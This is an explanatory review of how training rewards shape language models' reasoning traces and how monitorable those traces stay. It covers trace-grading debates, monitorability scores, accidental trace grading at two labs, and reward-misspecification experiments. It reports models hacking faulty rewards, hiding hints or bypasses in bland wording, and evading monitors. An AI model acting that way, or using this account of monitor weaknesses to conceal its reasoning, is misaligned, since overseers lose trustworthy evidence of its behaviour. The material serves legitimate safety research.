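Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts a trace of $T$ tokens off after each token and asks the model to answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after $k$ tokens, then

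$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a 90% probability before writing anything and the probability stays there, CIR is zero. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second half, CIR is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms. CIR undervalues checking. If the probability rises from 10% to 90% a tenth of the way through and the rest of the trace verifies the result, CIR is only 0.05, even though the answer depended on the trace just as much.

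The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses GPT-4o-mini as a verifier. The researchers remove the stated answer from the trace and have the verifier work out the answer from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A low SR means the trace is too vague to follow on its own, though a high SR doesn't guarantee that every step is present.

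#### Training on answers alone

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle and short problem, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Often the model didn't need a trace to do the task. On the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, training it to answer directly worked about as well as training it with traces. On the other tasks, accuracy was 18 points higher on average with traces. On a set of matrix puzzles, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B's entire trace by the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

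The opposite happened on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and the traces became longer and more detailed. For the smallest Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters), trace length correlated with CIR at 0.70 and with SR at 0.59. Longer traces were therefore often more useful in these experiments, though all of them were short by current standards, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

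#### Adding examples or rewards

A few good examples before reinforcement learning made a large difference. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and first fine-tuned the model on traces by o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, without training it on the answers. After reinforcement learning, the approximate results were:

| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
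| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets.

Adding either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer raised both measures, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. The traces also contained more concrete steps and calculations. On tasks the model could hardly ever solve, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, because it gave the model no new information about how to solve them.

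The SR reward brings a learned judge back into training, since it depends on GPT-4o-mini's answers. An obvious exploit would be to copy the question into the trace, so that the verifier has the same information both times. The researchers tested a stricter version that also removes any restatement of the question, and the gains remained, so a live judge doesn't always lead to an obvious shortcut. But these runs were short (about 156 steps, or one pass through the training examples), and the wording of the traces was less varied than after fine-tuning on examples.

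### Telling the causes apart

A learned judge can reward length, lists or confident wording even when they don't improve the answer. A program that checks only answers can't reward these directly, but training with it alone can still lead to longer failed traces, more frequent use of "wait" and traces that the model doesn't need. These effects can come from the loss, the base model's habits or tasks that are too easy.

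Habits of style can also come from supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward, as R1's conversational tone did at first. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a more natural style, and a language model then rewrote others to match. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

A developer who sees traces changing can look for the pattern that each cause would predict:

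| Cause | Expected change in length | Expected change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| The judge overrates length | Growth on tasks that the judge scores | The judge's scores rise, but other raters see little improvement |
| Problems need more work | Growth mainly on hard problems | Accuracy rises, and falls again if traces are cut short |
| GRPO divides by length | Growth in wrong responses, with correct ones steady or shorter | Accuracy can level off while length keeps rising |
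| The task needs no trace | Traces shrink or become vague | Accuracy holds up even when the model answers directly |

These patterns can overlap, since most large training runs mix checked and judged tasks. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same checked problems and add the judged tasks for only one. If both copies wrote equally long responses to new general requests, the judge would be an unlikely cause. MiniMax did not publish such a comparison, so it is unknown how much its judge affected length.

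## Whether preference rewards should read the trace

A developer who trains with a reward model or an LLM judge has to decide whether to show it the reasoning trace or only the final answer. A judge given the trace can reward sounder reasoning, but it can also reward reasoning that merely looks sound. Some developers also read traces to check for misbehavior, and grading the traces may make them less reliable for this purpose.

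### Why developers want traces they can monitor

A trace monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads traces and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the output, substitute a safer action or investigate. OpenAI uses monitors to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour in its reasoning models and in the agents it runs internally.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect traces to be informative. First, the model needs the trace on hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token in a fixed number of layers, so a chain of steps too long for those layers has to pass through text that the model writes and then reads back. Second, the model often writes its reasoning down on easier tasks, even though it may not need to. Monitors can use this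 tendency, though training could weaken it.

Neither reason guarantees that a trace contains everything a monitor needs. A model can leave some relevant reasoning unwritten, and some harmful actions take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, therefore recommend using monitoring alongside other safety methods. Developers rely on monitoring to different degrees. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, writes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic doesn't currently rely on it much for the claims in its risk report.

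### The case against grading traces

If training rewards only correct answers, a model gains nothing by making its trace look good. The trace can then contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat, which is why it is worth monitoring. If the trace is graded too, the model may instead learn to write traces that the grader rates highly.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that training against a monitor can make traces less revealing without stopping most of the misbehaviour. The company acknowledged that training traces to meet specific criteria may improve performance in the short run. But, as quoted in the commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique*, it recommended against applying such pressure strongly to the most capable models until researchers find a way to avoid the drawback. OpenAI's stated policy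 is that no reward should grade the trace. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the company's investigation into the consequences when some rewards did so by accident.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a milder version of this rule, advising developers not to train traces to "look nice", all else being equal. The forum also declines to recommend publishing traces, because public exposure could create pressure to tidy them up. But it acknowledges that future research may favour supervising the reasoning process even if that somewhat reduces monitorability.

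A ban on grading traces is easier to apply than more selective rules, because a developer can check whether a reward function receives the trace by reading the code, whereas predicting which trace rewards will do harm requires a theory of how models respond to them. The ban also keeps the monitor's evidence independent of training. If a developer trains traces against a monitor, a later drop in warnings is no longer good evidence that the model behaves better.

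### The case for grading traces

Published training recipes rarely argue against OpenAI's position directly, but several of them grade traces anyway, for readability, safety or quality.

DeepSeek rewarded the trace directly to make it more readable, because R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. When training R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, so a trace with 900 such words out of 1,000 earned 0.9. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly reduced the model's performance, but the team kept the reward because people preferred the result. Using one language might also help a monitor that struggles with mixed languages.

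For safety, DeepSeek trained another reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This model scores the trace and the answer together so that it can detect harmful content in either. Including the trace makes sense when users can read it, because dangerous instructions are just as dangerous there as in the final answer.

#### Checklists drawn from preference pairs

The best case for grading quality comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*. They worked with open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer and two replies often receive similar scores. For each preference pair, they had GPT-4o list the considerations that made the chosen response better, such as the user's intent or a constraint in the request. During reinforcement learning, a judge model rated how well each new trace addressed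 every item on the list, on a five-step scale from 2 to 10. If the average rating is $\bar s$, the raw reward is

$$r^{\text{chk}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar s - 6}{4}\right)$$

A trace with an average of 6, which counts as adequate, earns nothing, and a worse one loses nothing.

Traces that score well on the checklist tend to lead to answers that score well, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.50 in the researchers' tests. Adding the two rewards together would partly reward the model twice for the same thing. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the trace reward that the answer's score already predicts:

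$$r^{\text{sur}} = \max\left(0,\ r^{\text{chk}} - \alpha\, r^{\text{out}}\right)$$

Here $r^{\text{out}}$ is a reward model's score for the answer, between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a running average of the ratio between the two rewards. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the trace has an average rating of 9 and the answer scores 0.8. The raw reward is 0.75 and the predicted part is 0.4, so the model receives the difference, 0.35, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses.

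The researchers trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 compare their outputs on three sets of requests. Models trained with the checklist reward beat those trained on the answer's score alone, with wins exceeding losses by 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points on average. They also beat models trained without the subtraction, by 1.7 to 8.8 points.

These results suggest that a judge can find useful information in a trace that isn't reflected in the answer's score. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning improved. A model could learn to mention the user's constraints in its trace without using them, though it would then be harder to explain why the replies got better. GPT-4o wrote the checklists and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so preferences the two OpenAI models share could account for some of the gain. Better replies also don't show that a monitor can still rely on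 the traces.

Korbak and colleagues, who support trace monitoring, suggest that developers might be justified in supervising traces if doing so greatly improved a model's alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly. They consider such an improvement plausible but far from certain.

### When a trace reward conflicts with the answer

In earlier experiments, some trace rewards made traces less informative, while others left them readable. Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) proposed a framework to explain the difference. They split the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a trace reward, which depends only on the text of the trace. The trace reward determines how the model may write as it works out what the output reward requires.

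| Category | Definition | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing a high-scoring trace makes the model do computations that improve its output | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Some trace scores highly and also accurately describes the computations that the output needs | No change |
| In conflict | No high-scoring trace can describe those computations | Falls |

A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, because a model can describe any plan in capitals. A reward for logically sound steps is aligned if it leads the model to better answers.

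One of their test tasks shows how a length penalty can cause a conflict. The model has to follow a sequence of coin flips and report the final state, which requires keeping track of the coin, and a monitor checks whether the trace contains reasoning about the coin. Under a severe length penalty, the model can keep track only by using abbreviations that a reader can no longer interpret with certainty.

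The effect of the penalty depends on how strict it is. Suppose a sequence has 30 steps and the model normally uses five tokens for each, such as "the coin is now heads", for a total of about 150 tokens. A penalty that starts at 200 tokens would be orthogonal, because the full description still fits. A penalty that starts at 30 tokens leaves room for one token per step, which is enough to track the coin but not to explain what the symbols mean.

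Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on the coin-flip task and a programming task, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which the model learns from material in its prompt rather than from changes to its weights. Monitorability collapsed under the rewards they had classified before training as in conflict and stayed high under the others. The conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn, which the researchers attribute to a strong default tendency to write reasoning openly. That difficulty could explain why some earlier experiments applied similar pressure and saw no loss of monitorability.

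Two tasks are little evidence for a general rule, and both had an output reward simple enough to analyse in advance. To classify a reward, a developer has to know what the model must compute to earn the output reward. This is clear for coin flips but much less clear for a learned judge of helpfulness, whose preferences the developer may only partly understand. The framework also assumes that traces are informative at the start, and it mainly covers reasoning done in the trace.

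### Long, short, hedged and tidy traces

Applying these definitions to the preferences from earlier sections is a matter of inference, not measurement. Most of them come out as orthogonal in ordinary cases, but several could turn into conflicts:

| Preferred trace | Likely category | Where it could conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Orthogonal | Rarely, since extra text leaves room for a full description |
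| Shorter | Orthogonal while the necessary steps fit | Hard problems that need more steps than the preference allows |
| More hedged | Orthogonal | Problems on which the model has no real doubt |
| Less hedged | Orthogonal | Problems on which the model is unsure or guessing |
| Tidier in layout | Orthogonal | Searches with many abandoned approaches, if tidiness means leaving them out |
| Sounder in its steps | Aligned | Steps that persuade the judge but play no part in reaching the answer |

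Even if a preference for length is orthogonal, it can do harm by burying an important sentence under thousands of tokens of repetition, which makes the trace less legible even though the information is there. Length is also a poor sign that a trace is informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compared several rewards on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and at both sizes the longest traces were not the most revealing. One of the rewards used mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to make traces more monitorable. It made them longer or shorter than ordinary training did, depending on a single setting.

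For short traces, the risk depends on how developers build the pairs. Hong and colleagues chose short traces that the model had written before any training for brevity. Those traces presumably described the reasoning in ordinary language, so the pairs mostly favoured leaving out repetition. Repeating the process, with each round choosing the shortest traces from an already terse model, would come closer to the severe penalty in the coin-flip task.

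Hedging needs more care because a monitor may need to know when the model is in doubt. If a model guesses, an accurate trace has to show it, and a reward that penalises every expression of doubt rules that out. Penalising only filler words would be safer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that lowers the reward for correct responses in three steps as words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" become more frequent. The penalty doesn't apply to mathematics and reasoning tasks in thinking mode, where these words are a legitimate part of the output and are most likely to accompany a real correction.

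A reward for tidiness can fail even without a conflict. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward that gave 50% of the score for a trace longer than 20 characters, 30% for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% for numbered lists. The reward at first seemed to make the model's outputs more readable, but it often led to reward hacking. A model can meet all three conditions without any sound reasoning, so the reward did little to encourage better steps.

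Rewards for sound reasoning are the most likely to be aligned, as long as the judge can recognise it. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for models that work with images and text, a judge grades traces for logical consistency, factual accuracy and structure. The first two should help the model reach correct answers. But judges can mistake the appearance of careful thought for sound reasoning, and would then be rewarding style. The sufficiency reward that Yu and colleagues tested is less exposed to this problem because the verifier has to work out the answer from the trace instead of rating it.

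### What published recipes disclose

Developers differ in how much of the output their rewards read, and many descriptions are incomplete:

| Model | Does preference training or a learned judge use the trace? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The helpfulness reward reads only the final answer; the safety reward reads both |
| MiniMax-M1 | The judge assesses long reasoning outputs |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO trains on whole traces, but no judge chose between them |
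| Ministral 3 | The reward model reads only the answer |
| Qwen3, GLM-4.5, Llama Nemotron, Kimi K2 | Not clear from the published descriptions |

DeepSeek's recipe combines two of the positions. The team applied the helpfulness reward only to the final answer, to minimise interference with the reasoning, but graded the same traces for language and safety. By the framework's definitions, the language reward is orthogonal if the model can express its reasoning equally well in the target language. The small loss in performance suggests that this wasn't quite true, or that some steps were easier in another language. The safety reward is harder to classify. The model can drop harmful material that the answer doesn't need without making the answer worse, but if it intends to do something harmful and is penalised for saying so, the safety reward can conflict with the reward on the answer.

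*MiniMax-M1* attributes its judge's length bias to the difficulty of assessing long chains of thought, which implies that the judge was given the traces. The length-seeking that followed is an example of a trace reward going wrong without an obvious conflict, since a longer trace can still describe everything the model does.

By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues used no explicit trace reward in Olmo 3 Think's preference stage, but any consistent difference between chosen and rejected traces acts like one. For example, training would favour openness about uncertainty if the stronger model's traces were more open, and concealment if they were less open, even if nobody intended either. In the reinforcement learning stage, about a fifth of the prompts were general chat requests, and a Qwen3 32B judge scored the model's responses to them from 0 to 1. Ettinger and colleagues write only that the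 judge receives "the response", so it is unclear whether the judge also reads the trace.

Developers also select traces before any reward applies. When preparing examples for supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code, and the Qwen3 team removed traces that showed signs of guesswork. Ettinger and colleagues discarded traces with excessive repetition or with Chinese political values. These filters are much weaker than reinforcement learning against a judge, because the model can't keep adapting to them. Still, examples without guesswork may only teach a model not to mention its guesses, an effect that a survey of rewards alone would miss.

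### Pressure from the answer alone

As with the DPO pairs in *Thinking LLMs*, hiding the trace from the judge doesn't keep it out of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes a trace $\tau$ and then an answer $a$, and the reward $R(a)$ depends only on the answer. In its simplest form, the training update is

$$R(a)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,\tau)\Big]$$

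The reward multiplies both terms, so training makes the trace more likely whenever the answer scores well.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways a preference about answers can spread to traces. First, both terms share the weights $\theta$, so a model that learns to write answers of a certain kind may begin to write its traces that way too. Second, the answer depends on the trace. If traces that avoid a topic tend to lead to answers that avoid it, rewarding those answers also reinforces those traces.

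The researchers tested this on three tasks by penalising a feature of the answer and then looking for the same feature in the trace. In one task, the model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised if its answer contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded form disappeared from the traces too, although no reward depended on them. Part of this could be a real change of method, since a model can factor the derivative without expanding it first. A second task gives clearer evidence, because the prompt included a hint with the correct answer and the model kept using it. The model was penalised for mentioning the hint in its final answer, and its traces then mentioned the hint much less often.

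These tasks are a demanding test because they penalised something the model relied on. An ordinary preference for helpful or polite replies may affect traces less. The results are consistent with the view that models keep writing down the reasoning they need to write down, because they did not need to write down the material that went missing. But the results weaken the claim that excluding the trace from the reward is enough to preserve it.

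Raters can also put indirect pressure on traces. Korbak and colleagues point out that if people see traces while rating outputs, the traces may influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings can pass on that influence, even if its input never includes a trace.

#### Keeping the update away from the trace

To block the route through shared weights, a developer can use separate models for the trace and the answer. To block the route through the answer's dependence on the trace, the developer can drop the penalty from the first term of the update and keep it in the second, so that the penalty no longer affects which traces training reinforces. In two of the three tasks, these remedies made traces easier to monitor with little or no loss of performance. In the task with the hint, combining them brought the training reward close to zero.

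Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, took a related approach to supervised fine-tuning. They wanted to correct small mistakes that a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model made during long programming tasks, such as repeating a step that had already failed. Their loss rewards the model only for predicting the action tokens, which are mainly its tool calls and the markers that end its reasoning or its turn. On the trace tokens, the loss applies a penalty that grows as their probabilities move away from the original model's. The penalty matters because the same weights produce both the trace and the actions, so leaving the trace out of the loss would not stop it from changing.

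The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 60.7 to 69.1, while it wrote about as much reasoning per step as before. Sandha and colleagues take this as a sign that the training changed how the model acts without changing how it thinks, though the content of the reasoning could still have changed.

A developer could in principle do the same with DPO. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of a part for the trace and a part for the answer, so the loss could include only the answer's part and penalize changes to the trace's part. The labels would then have no direct effect on how the model reasons. But this would work better for preferences about the final answer than for delta learning, which is meant to improve the reasoning itself. Olmo 3's gains on mathematics and programming came from training on whole traces, and a model that learned only from the answers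 would probably lose much of them.

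## What measurements show about readability to monitors

A trace can be easy to read and still leave out what a monitor needs. Suppose a patient describes a symptom to a model and adds that it's probably nothing. The model reviews the possible causes in clear sentences and concludes that the patient can wait. Without the patient's remark, it would have recommended seeing a doctor more often, but a monitor reading the trace would find no sign that the remark swayed the advice.

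OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test called Patient Opinion, in which a change to a health question shifted the model's answers, but its traces contained a rationale that looked independent of the change.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a trace can fail a monitor. The relevant information may be missing, or it may be in a form the monitor can't understand. Only the second is a failure of legibility. They also point out that a trace doesn't have to be complete. For example, a model doing long multiplication can leave out 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor already knows it.

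*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate traces for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both. But the trace in the patient example could too, since a reader could reach the same advice from it. Researchers have to compare the model's answers with and without the remark to find out whether it mattered.

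### How researchers score monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the trace whether the change affected the answer. A process test uses problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

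The usual score is called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of actual cases that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. Here are four imaginary monitors looking for reward hacking:

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest traces left alone | g-mean² |
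|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 60% | 90% | 0.54 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Rarely flags anything | 18% | 99% | 0.18 |

A monitor scores poorly if it is good at only one half of the job. The last monitor scores below a coin toss, even though its warnings are much more reliable, so a score under 0.25 doesn't mean the traces contain no information.

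Intervention tests need a correction because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. A quarter of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway, so the monitor shouldn't have to attribute those to the hint. The hint accounts for the remaining share, $(0.8-0.2)/0.8 = 0.75$. If the monitor flags 60% of the traces that end in the hinted answer, its corrected TPR, which is capped at 1, is $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$. The score multiplies this by the geometric mean of the TNRs with and without the hint. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.72.

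The correction is sensitive to noise. Guan and colleagues sample 30 answers with the hint and 30 without. If the hint has no effect, the difference between the two samples will still be positive about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that doesn't exist. Late in one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, the score on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to fall, which Guan and colleagues traced to this problem. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. By that standard, the late results were too unreliable to report.

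### Longer traces and longer training

OpenAI found that a monitor almost always did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final outputs. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model reasoning at length could perform about as well as a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, though it took more compute to run. OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

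Longer traces seem to help monitors mainly within a single model. The information-theory study of monitorability found that the longest traces aren't always the most revealing across models trained with different rewards. Still, methods that shorten traces could remove reasons as well as repetition.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but noted that it had data from only two runs and that much larger runs might behave differently.

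OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, and Astra's traces were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on Patient Opinion and a test of destructive actions.

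Wording made a difference too. When Astra got around a restriction in a programming task, it often described the workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the restriction. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of traces. If that's right, monitorability can fall substantially without a reward on traces. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, though, because the two models differ in many ways. One possible factor is that Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning.

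### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces while training several released models, despite its policy against doing so. It had built a system to detect trace grading automatically and ran it on past training runs. In some of those runs, the LLM judges that graded the model's attempts could see the traces. Redwood Research, which reviewed the investigation at OpenAI's invitation, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

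To look for damage, OpenAI compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable effect on the scores. It also checked monitorability across the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, which left the score unchanged, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately rewarded or penalised properties of traces, such as how confident they sounded, to see how much pressure it takes to change them. The pressure wasn't enough to change them, although all but one experiment graded more samples than were graded by accident in any released model.

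Redwood Research mostly agreed with the conclusion. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. A large, obvious effect would have shown up in these tests.

OpenAI could have missed a small effect. Redwood points out that two graders without access to the trace could easily disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, which could hide an effect on 1% of the scores. Redwood guesses that the whole training run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader saw 1.5% of them and the trace changed 1% of its scores, 1.5 billion tokens would have been affected. That is more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how fast monitorability declines.

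The average score could also miss a narrow change. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the graded traces and gets a lower score each time. That would be about 15 attempts in every million, but over a long run the model might learn to stop mentioning it. The monitorability tests might all miss this, because the rest of the trace would look the same. Redwood put the chance that the accident suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, the trace would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

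### The Anthropic case

Anthropic had disclosed a larger accident a few weeks earlier. Redwood Research wrote that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview had exposed the reasoning trace to the reward. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) confirms the figure and says the error was limited to three areas: using computers through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

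According to Anthropic's document, the code that could see the traces in some cases included preference models, a kind of reward model. Any bias those models had toward length, tidiness or confident wording could therefore have shaped the traces directly. Anthropic doesn't say what share of episodes involved a preference model, or how much the traces changed the scores.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the grading error significantly affected the model's reasoning, and two relevant tests don't settle the question. When researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it wasn't hiding useful information in its exact choice of words. A trace can pass that test and still omit the reason for an answer. In the second test, the model had to carry out a side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8%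 of attempts with long traces, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The increase could be due to the grading error or to the model being more capable. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 can't show which, since the error affected both models.

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the error with little effort by inspecting 100 random inputs to its reward functions. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the chance that a sample of that size would include none of them is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would probably have missed an earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. A more thorough test is to change only the trace and see whether the reward changes.

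Redwood thinks Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and it also doubts that these accidents are the main reason. It suspects that rewards for good answers also shape the trace, because Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between the two.

### When the reward differs from the task

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when nobody grades the trace but the reward on the answer is wrong. They trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano on three tasks, each with a faulty reward:

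- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, and the model earned a reward only for exceeding it.
- In the judge task, the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, and earned most for favouring the one labelled as Gemini's over the one labelled as Claude's.
- In the programming task, it earned a reward for code that passed some of the tests but failed at least one.

Each case also had a control model, trained from the same base model on the same prompts but with the correct reward. Any systematic difference between the two models' traces must come from the reward. This avoids a weakness of hint tests, where a monitor can succeed just by spotting that the model mentioned the hint. The controls also show how often an output looks like a hack without being one. On the programming task, control models wrote partly correct code 11% to 15% of the time, presumably because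 the problems were hard.

The models learned to hack the faulty rewards, and did so in at least 93% of cases on the length and judge tasks and at least 59% on programming. A monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, received the stated task, the prompt and the trace, but not the output. It flagged only 18% of the hacks on average.

On the length task, models wrote traces about staying within the limit and then gave answers up to three times too long. On the judge task, the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. On the programming task, some traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code", while others contained a draft of the faulty solution, which the monitor could check. Results varied so much between training runs that the programming averages are rough.

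A stronger monitor helped only a little. GPT-5.6-luna scored about 0.1 higher on average than the older GPT-4.1-mini, but it was no better at catching hacks on the judge task, where the traces contained almost no evidence of them.

These rewards were extreme. An ordinary reward model may prefer longer answers, but it wouldn't reward a model only for breaking an explicit limit. Yan and Hewitt therefore repeated the length task without stating the limit in the prompt, which is closer to how length bias works in practice. Average monitorability fell from 0.21 to 0.19 on one measure and from 0.32 to 0.23 on the other. Longer traces also weren't necessarily more revealing. Gpt-oss-20b wrote slightly longer traces than gpt-oss-120b but scored much lower. The larger model more often listed the topics it planned to cover, which helped the monitor predict a long answer.

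The researchers also gave traces from the hacking models to the untrained base model and had it write the answer. With traces from the ordinary length task, the base model exceeded the limit about 90% of the time. Something in the traces evidently led to long answers, yet the monitor usually didn't recognise it as a hack.

A developer can catch an overlong answer without a trace monitor by counting its words, so the results matter more for faults that are hard to see in the output. The results also fit the idea that models write down mainly what they need to work out. Giving a high score to whichever answer is labeled "Gemini" takes almost no reasoning, so a model would have little need to write it down.

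#### Telling the model what the reward favours

Yan and Hewitt noticed that the models wrote about whatever was in their prompts, so they tried adding a description of the real reward to the prompt. The developer doesn't need to know what is wrong with the reward to use this method. During an ordinary training run, they saved outputs and their rewards for 50 extra prompts. They picked the five prompts with the most varied rewards and asked a language model to guess what the reward favoured. It proposed eight descriptions, and they kept the one that most increased the untrained model's reward when added to the prompt.

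They then restarted training from the base model, including the description in the prompt for half of the attempts at each problem. If they had included it for every attempt, nearly all the traces, good and bad, would have mentioned the reward, and training would not have favoured mentioning it. When updating the model, they removed the description from the prompt so that the model learned to mention the reward unprompted.

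The table gives averages over the three models. The first measure is whether the monitor can identify which outputs are hacks, using the correction for intervention tests. The second is whether it can identify which models had the faulty reward, even if a particular output isn't a hack.

| Task | Spotting hacks, ordinary training | Spotting hacks, with description | Spotting the faulty reward, ordinary training | Spotting the faulty reward, with description |
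|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judge | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The gains are 24 and 42 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They came almost entirely from the monitor catching more cases, with its average true positive rate rising from 18% to 85%. In one programming trace, the model stated outright that it needed to write a buggy solution. The two measures differ most on programming because a model that tries to fail some tests but fails all of them doesn't count as hacking, so the monitor loses points on the first measure even though it correctly identifies the model's intention.

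However, some of the alarms really were false. In the judge task, the correct reward favoured a tie because people had liked both answers equally. The language model described this as a preference for ties regardless of quality, which sounds like a faulty reward, and the monitor then wrongly flagged control models.

The method makes hacking visible but doesn't stop it. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, mostly because one model didn't fully learn the length hack the second time. The description may often be more useful than the training, because a developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini's answers regardless of quality can fix the reward instead of training a model to disclose the hack.

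### How the training data affects monitorability

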